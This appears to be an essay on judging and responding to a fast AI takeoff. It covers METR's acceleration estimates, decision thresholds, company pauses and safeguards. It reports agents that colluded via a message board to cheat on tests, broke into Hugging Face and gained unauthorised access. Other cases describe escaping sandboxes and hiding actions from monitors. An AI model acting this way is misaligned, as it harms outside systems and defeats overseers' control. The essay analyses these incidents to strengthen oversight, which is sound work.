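Factories and power supply lag because they take time to build. In the scenario, China already has enough electricity for the world's largest single data centre but is at least a year from having the chips to fill it. Clinical trials lag because bodies take time to respond to treatment, and law lags because legislatures and courts have fixed procedures.

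The order of arrival matters because a danger that develops at software speed can appear long before slower protections against it. Suppose that designing a dangerous virus takes a year, as does designing a vaccine against it, and that AI cuts each to a day. The attacker still needs perhaps two months in a laboratory, and the defender perhaps eight months for trials, manufacturing and injections. AI has helped the defender a great deal, since the vaccine now arrives 8 months after the outbreak instead of 20. But even perfect vaccine design can't shorten those eight months much further, and many more people can now design a virus.

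The virus, meanwhile, needs no factory once it is spreading. If cases double every week and nothing slows them, 100 infections become more than 100 million in 20 weeks, long before the vaccine is ready. At that rate, a four-week delay means sixteen times as many cases. Forethought points out that a key American meeting on authorising Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the regulator to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

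The order isn't entirely fixed, because companies decide who gets a new model first. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March and releases a smaller version in July, after giving outside evaluators only a week to test it. They find that, with some extra training on biological data, the smaller model is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. It resists misuse while it stays on the company's servers, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights. Giving vaccine developers access to Agent-3 in March would have given them a four-month head start.

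### Three ways the year could continue

The acceleration could continue, it could stall, or people could decide to slow it. Early decisions have to make sense in all three cases, because no one will know yet which to expect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it depends on everything happening in 2027.

If the acceleration continues, the first sign would be another estimate like METR's, clearly above 1.7, without a matching increase in the chips available for experiments. This might be visible within a few months, since in the scenario algorithmic progress goes from 4 to 25 times its normal pace between March and August. In hindsight, it would seem wise to have secured the weights early, told allied governments what was happening and settled who had the authority to stop a training run, and foolish to have waited for a public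 release or for the unemployment figures. Continuing AI development at all might also seem foolish. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

In a stall, companies would put more and more AI labour into research while the pace of progress stayed the same. This would have to last longer than one training run, because an ordinary gap between two models looks similar. Naam's figures could be an early sign of a stall at OpenAI. The possible causes of a stall listed in the August update include a shortage of data and AI work that people can't trust enough to use. Brendan Halstead, one of the update's authors, gives a 25% chance that, because of delays missing from the model, it would take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly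 everything.

Repairing vulnerable software, expanding vaccine production and hiring officials who understand AI would look sensible after a stall, because they are useful anyway. Decisions that are hard to undo, such as granting emergency powers with no end date or spending a family's retirement savings, would look much worse. Relaxing completely would also be a mistake, because the existing models would still be good at hacking and a stall would give slower protections time to catch up.

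The first sign of a deliberate slowdown would be the leading company moving chips away from training stronger models and letting outsiders confirm it. An announcement wouldn't be enough, because a company can delay a release and continue the research internally. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, as their group proposes in Plan A. Agreeing beforehand on how to check competitors and on the conditions for resuming training would look wise, because a pause by only the most cautious company could let a less careful one take the lead.

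A successful slowdown would also be hard to recognise afterwards. If 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, many people would conclude that the warnings had been wrong, even though the group's forecast assumes that nobody slows down. Records of how many chips and how much AI labour each company had used for research would help show whether progress had stalled on its own or people had deliberately slowed it.

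## Judging whether a takeoff has begun

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its research records, which AI companies seldom show to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. But the report is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

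### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data. Zvi lists the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records.

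The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new rate at 29 points a year, so the earlier rate would be about 15.

METR's overall judgement is looser than this interval because METR also weighed interviews and data it can't publish. Most of the team think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding a little more credible.

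More chips don't explain the acceleration. METR is confident that the computing used for training did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of the pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculate.

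So far AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

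METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic progress, computing for training, computing for experiments, or data. This bears directly on Whitfill and Wu's worry that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Readers can't check that view independently because Anthropic redacted the details.

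Besides details about bottlenecks, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it. It was allowed to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic had also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

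Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, since every competitor could use a precise account of what speeds up research. But withholding the details means that anyone outside Anthropic who acts on the central finding has to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself says the public must do so more than is ideal.

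### How firm the figure is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is a particular problem for the newest models, which already solve most of the easier tasks, so their place on the scale depends on how hard the few remaining tasks are.

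The estimate also depends on the choice of models. According to Bot Mutiny, it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate how much the company has sped up since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure is weaker evidence about Anthropic. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

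Another question is whether Anthropic's progress sped up or only jumped once. Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, the company's largest model family, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models weaken that case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well.

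An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. If it doubled and stayed there, two years of progress would still take a year. A year of data from one company is too little to establish a continuing rise, though METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. If the pace is still rising, the next few models should lie clearly above the new trend, and if Anthropic's speed-up was only temporary, they should lie on or below it.

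### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger protections, includes a threshold for accelerated research. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". It is meant to warn the company early enough to prepare before AI can do the research alone.

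In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

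Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

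In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that the threshold seems to have been crossed already.

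On METR's central figures, the total pace of progress has about doubled, but counting only AI's share of the increase gives only about 1.8 times the earlier pace. That earlier period already included some help from AI, so the increase over an unassisted pace would be somewhat larger. Plausible estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so it hardly matters whether one indicator gives 1.97 or 2.03. An early warning that requires the company to be sure of a doubling will probably come late.

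McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including the company's status under its policy and what it would do to strengthen safety and security.

### Why productivity figures mislead

People at AI companies often describe the speed-up in terms of their own productivity, and their estimates are much larger than METR's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls little weight because people voted by adding an emoji to a message. Even accurate answers would measure only individual productivity, which can rise more than the pace of research,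 since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

One way to judge a claim that AI has multiplied employees' productivity is to ask what would follow if it were literally true. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for an earlier figure of fourfold. If that figure were right, Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI help if every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a fourfold gain very unlikely, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were real.

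Counting code isn't enough to tell whether a takeoff has begun. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that each implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

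Surveys have a similar problem. In one METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Presumably they spend some of the time saved on work that wasn't worth doing before.

An experiment would be better evidence than any of this, and METR has tried to run one. Using data from early 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It then started a larger experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why that experiment became unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the gain. METR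 had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part.

### Five indicators

The indicators below more directly measure what matters, which is how fast the models improve and who is doing the work. None is sufficient alone.

| Indicator | Latest value | Who can see it | Reading that would suggest a takeoff | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the capabilities index | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anyone for public models; the company and its evaluators for internal ones | Clearly above 1.9 at the next assessment, without faster growth in chips | Depends on assumptions about task difficulty; models run out of hard benchmarks |
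| Task length | At least 16 hours at 50% success (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Anyone for public tests; the company for real work | Each doubling takes less time than the last, on real work as well as in tests | Test tasks are tidier than real ones; few tests are long enough |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% at Anthropic (August 2026) | The company, which decides whether to publish it | More than half, while models also improve faster | The company's own AI does the rating; the easiest work probably comes first |
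| Algorithmic efficiency | Public estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year | The company; METR saw Anthropic's figures but can't publish them | Doublings much faster than every 4.5 months, without faster growth in staff or chips | One-off savings look like a trend |
| Gap between internal and public models | About three weeks of progress at Anthropic, by dprkay's estimate | The company and its evaluators | A gap that widens from one model to the next | Companies also hold models back for safety or cost |

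The share of research led by AI comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The share was under 1% in February. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the research is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the research was. Tadepalli's argument about the last few tasks is a reason to doubt that. The share could also reach 60% without much effect on progress if AI led many small projects while people still made the few decisions that mattered.

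Estimates of how fast AI task length is growing are more reliable than estimates of the length itself. ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 16 hours might be as little as 7 or as much as 37. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. If there are no tests hard enough for newer models, their measured progress would level off, which would look much like a stall.

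Naam argues that most of these measures have a deeper problem, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is rarely like that. Naam finds that internal data from Google, like the data from OpenAI, shows AI completing much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks imply. Anthropic has not released comparable data on the length of real tasks its models complete, and doing so would help a lot to resolve the disagreement.

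The larger the gap between internal and public models, the more progress outsiders can't see. On METR's graph, two of Anthropic's unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress, which is reassuringly small. But this comparison doesn't cover models still in training, and the gap can grow quickly if a company stops releasing its best models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2.

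The indicators are more informative in combination. If the index and algorithmic efficiency both speed up while staff and chips keep growing at the same rate, AI labour is the most likely cause. If only the index speeds up, the company may just have got better at benchmarks. Most people can see only the public half of the first two rows, where the acceleration is hardest to find. Governments and households will therefore usually have to decide without conclusive evidence.

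### Deciding before the evidence is complete

They can still decide sensibly when to act, because the decision depends on how much harm acting too early or too late would do, as well as on the probability of a takeoff. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeoff has begun. A new report then contains a finding that is three times as likely if a takeoff has begun as if it hasn't, say 60% rather than 20%. In 100 such cases, a takeoff would have begun in 20, and the finding would turn up in 12 of those and in 16 of the other 80. The chance of a takeoff is now 12 out of 28, or 43%.

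Even at a 43% chance that a takeoff has begun, the official should act if waiting during a real takeoff would do nine times as much damage as acting on a false alarm. If acting on a false alarm does 1 unit of damage, the expected damage from waiting is 0.43 × 9, or about 3.9, while the expected damage from acting is 0.57 × 1, or about 0.6. The two are equal when the chance of a takeoff is 10%, so the official should act at any probability above that. In general, the threshold is the damage from acting on a false alarm divided by the sum of that damage and the damage from waiting during a real takeoff.

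The official doesn't need to be sure of the starting figures. If the finding were only 1.5 times as likely in a takeoff as without one, the result would be 27%. If the official began at 5% and kept the factor of three, it would be 14%. Both are above the 10% threshold. The decision changes only if the official began below about 4%, or if acting would do little good. If acting in time would prevent only a third of the damage, the 9 becomes a 3 and the threshold rises to 25%.

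A more likely mistake is to count the same evidence several times. METR's assessment and the figure for Haiku 5.5 rest on the same index, and Cotra's remark about the threshold was a comment on METR's report, so the three should count as little more than one piece of evidence. If the official treated them as independent, and each tripled the odds of a takeoff, the official's estimate would rise from 20% to 87%. Naam's figures come from different companies and tasks, so they should count separately as evidence against a takeoff.

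Each step has its own threshold, and this is why cheap steps need so much less evidence than costly ones.

| Illustrative step | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of delay in a real takeoff | Act above | At 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree who will decide, and ask for the latest figures | 1 | 99 | 1% | Act |
| Move a team from other work for a month | 1 | 9 | 10% | Act |
| Close a large programme that would be hard to restart | 3 | 2 | 60% | Wait |

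If a step can be undone, an official can justify it at a lower probability of takeoff, because a false alarm does less damage. Suppose a measure does 1 unit of harm for every month it lasts, and not having it in a takeoff does 9 units. If the official has to commit to it for a year, a false alarm does 12 units of harm, and the measure is justified only when the probability of a takeoff is above 57%. If the official can cancel it after a month, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and the threshold falls to 10%. An official who can't justify a drastic step can therefore often justify a short version of it with a fixed end date.

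Before taking an irreversible step, it can be worth waiting for one more piece of evidence. If the probability of a takeoff is 43%, another independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 69%, and an equally strong finding against a takeoff would lower it to 20%. Either result would make the decision about the large programme much easier. Waiting makes sense if the evidence is due soon and the delay would do little harm, but not if the next reliable report is six months away, since a fast takeoff could be half over by then.

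### Triggers and stand-down conditions

Few people do these calculations well in a crisis, which is another reason to agree on triggers beforehand. A usable trigger specifies what must be observed, who will check for it, what step follows and the deadline for that step. "Respond if AI progress becomes dangerously fast" specifies none of these.

Anthropic's threshold required a doubling. The best estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company told the public that the threshold had not been crossed. It would be better to take minor steps once an outside evaluator with access to the company's data can't rule out a doubling. METR's review would already have met that standard. Major steps could require a doubling on two measures that don't share data, such as the capabilities index and the length of real tasks the models complete. The evidence from November doesn't meet that condition,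 given what Naam found at OpenAI.

Triggers also need a rule for missing information. A company under pressure might refuse a request or postpone a report, and its benchmarks might stop being informative when they matter most. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was already less sure of its low rating for automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated. If no reliable reading arrives by an agreed date, the cheap steps should start anyway, so that a company can't avoid every trigger by measuring nothing. An outside evaluator should also choose some of the tests, because a company that knows which score triggers an unwelcome step has a reason to stay just below it. Governments can rely on such triggers only where the law requires companies to report the figures.

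Stand-down conditions, which determine when emergency measures end, are easy to neglect because nobody wants to discuss ending them during an alarm. Without them, a false alarm does more harm and makes people more reluctant to act on the next one. The simplest condition is an expiry date, say 90 days, after which a measure ends unless someone with the authority to renew it publicly gives reasons for doing so. A longer measure could also end once progress has stayed below 1.5 times the old pace for two new generations of models, since one slow reading could be an ordinary gap.

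The level for standing down should be lower than the level for starting. If both were set at two, an estimate that moved between 1.9 and 2.1 would switch the measures on and off with every report, though nothing had really changed. The decision to stand down should also depend on why progress slowed. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed research, the alarm can end, but someone should keep watching the chip supply. If companies agreed to slow down, ending the measures could start the acceleration again.

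## What AI companies should do first

An AI company's staff will probably recognise a takeoff before anyone else, so the company has to take the first steps. Anthropic may already have reached this point. On 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. In a document dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest public model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Counting expected models is sensible for an early warning, because a company needs months to strengthen its security.

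### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious accident of 2026, shows how much a company can miss. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a research model it never meant to release. The agents used a shared message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

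| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains unauthorised internet access |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; the security team starts repairs, and the tests later resume |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
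| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then tells Hugging Face and the public |

The leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't know about the message board, although a team at their company had seen messages on it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

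The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check their method too.

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is biased in the monitor's favor, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A company can therefore reduce the danger quickly by applying its existing safeguards to its internal work.

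### Six steps, in order

The timings in the table are a suggestion and count from the company's recognition date.

| Step | When to start | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the government and outside evaluators | First day | Leaks and political pressure | Evaluators hear of problems only after the company has dealt with them |
| Hold scale-ups of automated research | First day | Lost progress, and perhaps a lost lead | Work moves to systems that the hold doesn't cover |
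| Protect the model weights | First day, though it takes months to finish | Slower research and fewer new products | The number of people with access creeps back up |
| Keep people able to review the work | First week | Idle chips | Reviewers dismiss warnings that turn out to be right |
| Move staff and compute to safety | First week | Delayed products and models | People return to their old jobs before the work is done |
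| Publish the conditions for resuming | Second week | Less freedom to restart early | The company rewrites the conditions to fit what it has achieved |

Telling the government comes first because it takes little effort and officials need as much time as possible. Chan and colleagues list what companies could report, including how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how the company divides its spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The list also covers how people supervise the AI, how the company decides to use it more widely and what has gone wrong. On the first day, a company can send whatever information it already has.

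Outside evaluators can check these figures, but the terms of their access matter. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the missed warning in May. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they note. METR had much wider access at Anthropic, but could not publish most of its key evidence. It would be better to let evaluators choose their own questions and to send their full report to the government, even if the public sees less of it. According to The Decoder, METR also wants to be able to run the models itself, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour when it investigates an accident.

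In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside it continuously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this commitment. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the May warning that same month. This would help only if the evaluator's contract let them call officials without the company's permission.

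A hold on scale-ups means that companies start no larger training runs, add no more AI models as researchers and give the existing ones no wider permissions. The reason is that a fault in one model can spread to the successors it helps to build. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a practical way to begin. After an incident, the company stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

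The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so the same chips can do about a sixth less work. Catching an attack a day early is worth that loss. Under another new rule, staff who receive a top-priority alert should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is quick by today's standards, but an agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, like those in AI 2027's ninth month, would do 25 hours' worth of human thinking in that time. During a takeoff, monitoring systems would need to stop the agent before people review the alert. Anthropic's new monitor for tests already blocks suspicious actions before they happen, and OpenAI says it wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems.

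AI companies should protect their model weights before they are certain a takeoff has begun, because they can't recover weights once someone has copied them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Two or three months is quick for a large company, but it would be a large part of a fast takeoff. The effort also overlooked tests at outside firms, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three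 incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July.

Human review can fail without anyone noticing. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. By spring, Anthropic was already creating training environments, the tasks and scoring rules with which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Some of its reviewers also dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults in the work and counting how many they find. If they miss too many, it should give them less AI work to review, even if that leaves expensive chips idle.

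The staff who move to safety need projects that can produce results within weeks. In one such project, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models behaved much better. This result is a good reason for companies to have the extra staff repair flawed environments first. Companies also urgently need better tests. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not warn of misalignment as severe as it found in the summer's incidents.

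An outsider should be able to tell whether the company has met its conditions for resuming. The company could require that monitors cover every agent with access to tools and that reviewers find nine out of ten planted faults. "When we are confident" is not a usable condition, because wanting to restart makes it easier for a company to become confident.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work more than once during 2026. Both described the safeguards they were adding, but their announcements didn't set a pass mark that outsiders could check.

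| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Staff couldn't check training environments fast enough | Changes to training environments | About a month | Anthropic re-certifies each repaired environment |
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Practice-based training of models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
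| Anthropic, summer | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some environments remained paused on 31 August | New monitors, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
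| Anthropic, November | Safety and security needed to catch up with development | General release of new advanced models, and the start of the next big training run | At least six weeks for the training run; no end date for the release pause | Anthropic judges its safeguards good enough |

Three of the five pauses followed an accident, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a warning alone. They were also short and covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. At ten times the present pace of research, a company that paused for 11 days would lose as much progress as it now makes in nearly four months, so companies would lose more by pausing just as pauses became more necessary.

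OpenAI announced its September training pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors.

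Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research had just reported further weaknesses found in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

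Amodei announced Anthropic's latest pause on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delayed training run's original start date or its new one. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This is close to the hold described above, except that safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

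OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, is better evidence that a company will act on a warning. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But a company can still use an unreleased model internally, and the Hugging Face attack came from internal tests.

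### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

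Over the next nine months, Anthropic nevertheless stopped or delayed work three times, so the change of policy clearly did not mean that it would never slow down. But all three decisions required much less sacrifice than the pause it had once promised, so they are weak evidence of whether it would stop development altogether with a competitor close behind. The old pledge might not have settled that question either, since Anthropic could and did withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

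Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one goal, an automated way to find weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months early. Such goals help people judge whether safety work is on schedule, but a company can miss one and keep training its models.

### Slowing alone

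The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that a careful company would lose customers, researchers and political influence to a less careful one. This objection has some merit. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June.

The loss was temporary, however, and Anthropic still had some of the strongest models in the autumn. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the November announcement, though some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index was adding it.

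Amodei also argues that careful companies influence others through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Zvi likes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but replies that a company could have the same influence from second place.

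The objection depends on what the leader would do with its influence. In an invented example, a careful company's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a three-month pause would reduce to 5%. A careless competitor's model has a 20% chance, and the competitor will build it whether or not the careful company pauses. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 28% without the pause and 24% with it, so pausing is better even if the careful company loses its lead.

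Now suppose that staying ahead would let the careful company halve the competitor's risk, perhaps by sharing its safeguards or persuading the government to require them. The total risk without the pause falls to 19%, so continuing is better. Pausing and continuing are equally risky if the company can reduce the competitor's risk from 20% to about 16%. A company that refuses to pause because it would lose influence should therefore explain how it is using that influence to make competitors safer, and by how much.

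A leading AI company can also pause for less time than its lead. With a four-month lead, it could spend two months on safeguards and still be ahead. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever that takes. If the work takes longer than the lead, the company will need its competitors to slow down too.

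### Continuing, pausing together or stopping

Once the danger becomes serious, a company following Redwood Research's plan for a responsible developer can continue with safeguards, join a coordinated pause or stop.

Continuing is reasonable only if the company can show that its safeguards would catch a model that was trying to evade them. OpenAI could not have shown this in July, when its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. An outside evaluator should judge this, because a company in a race has a strong incentive to find its own safeguards adequate.

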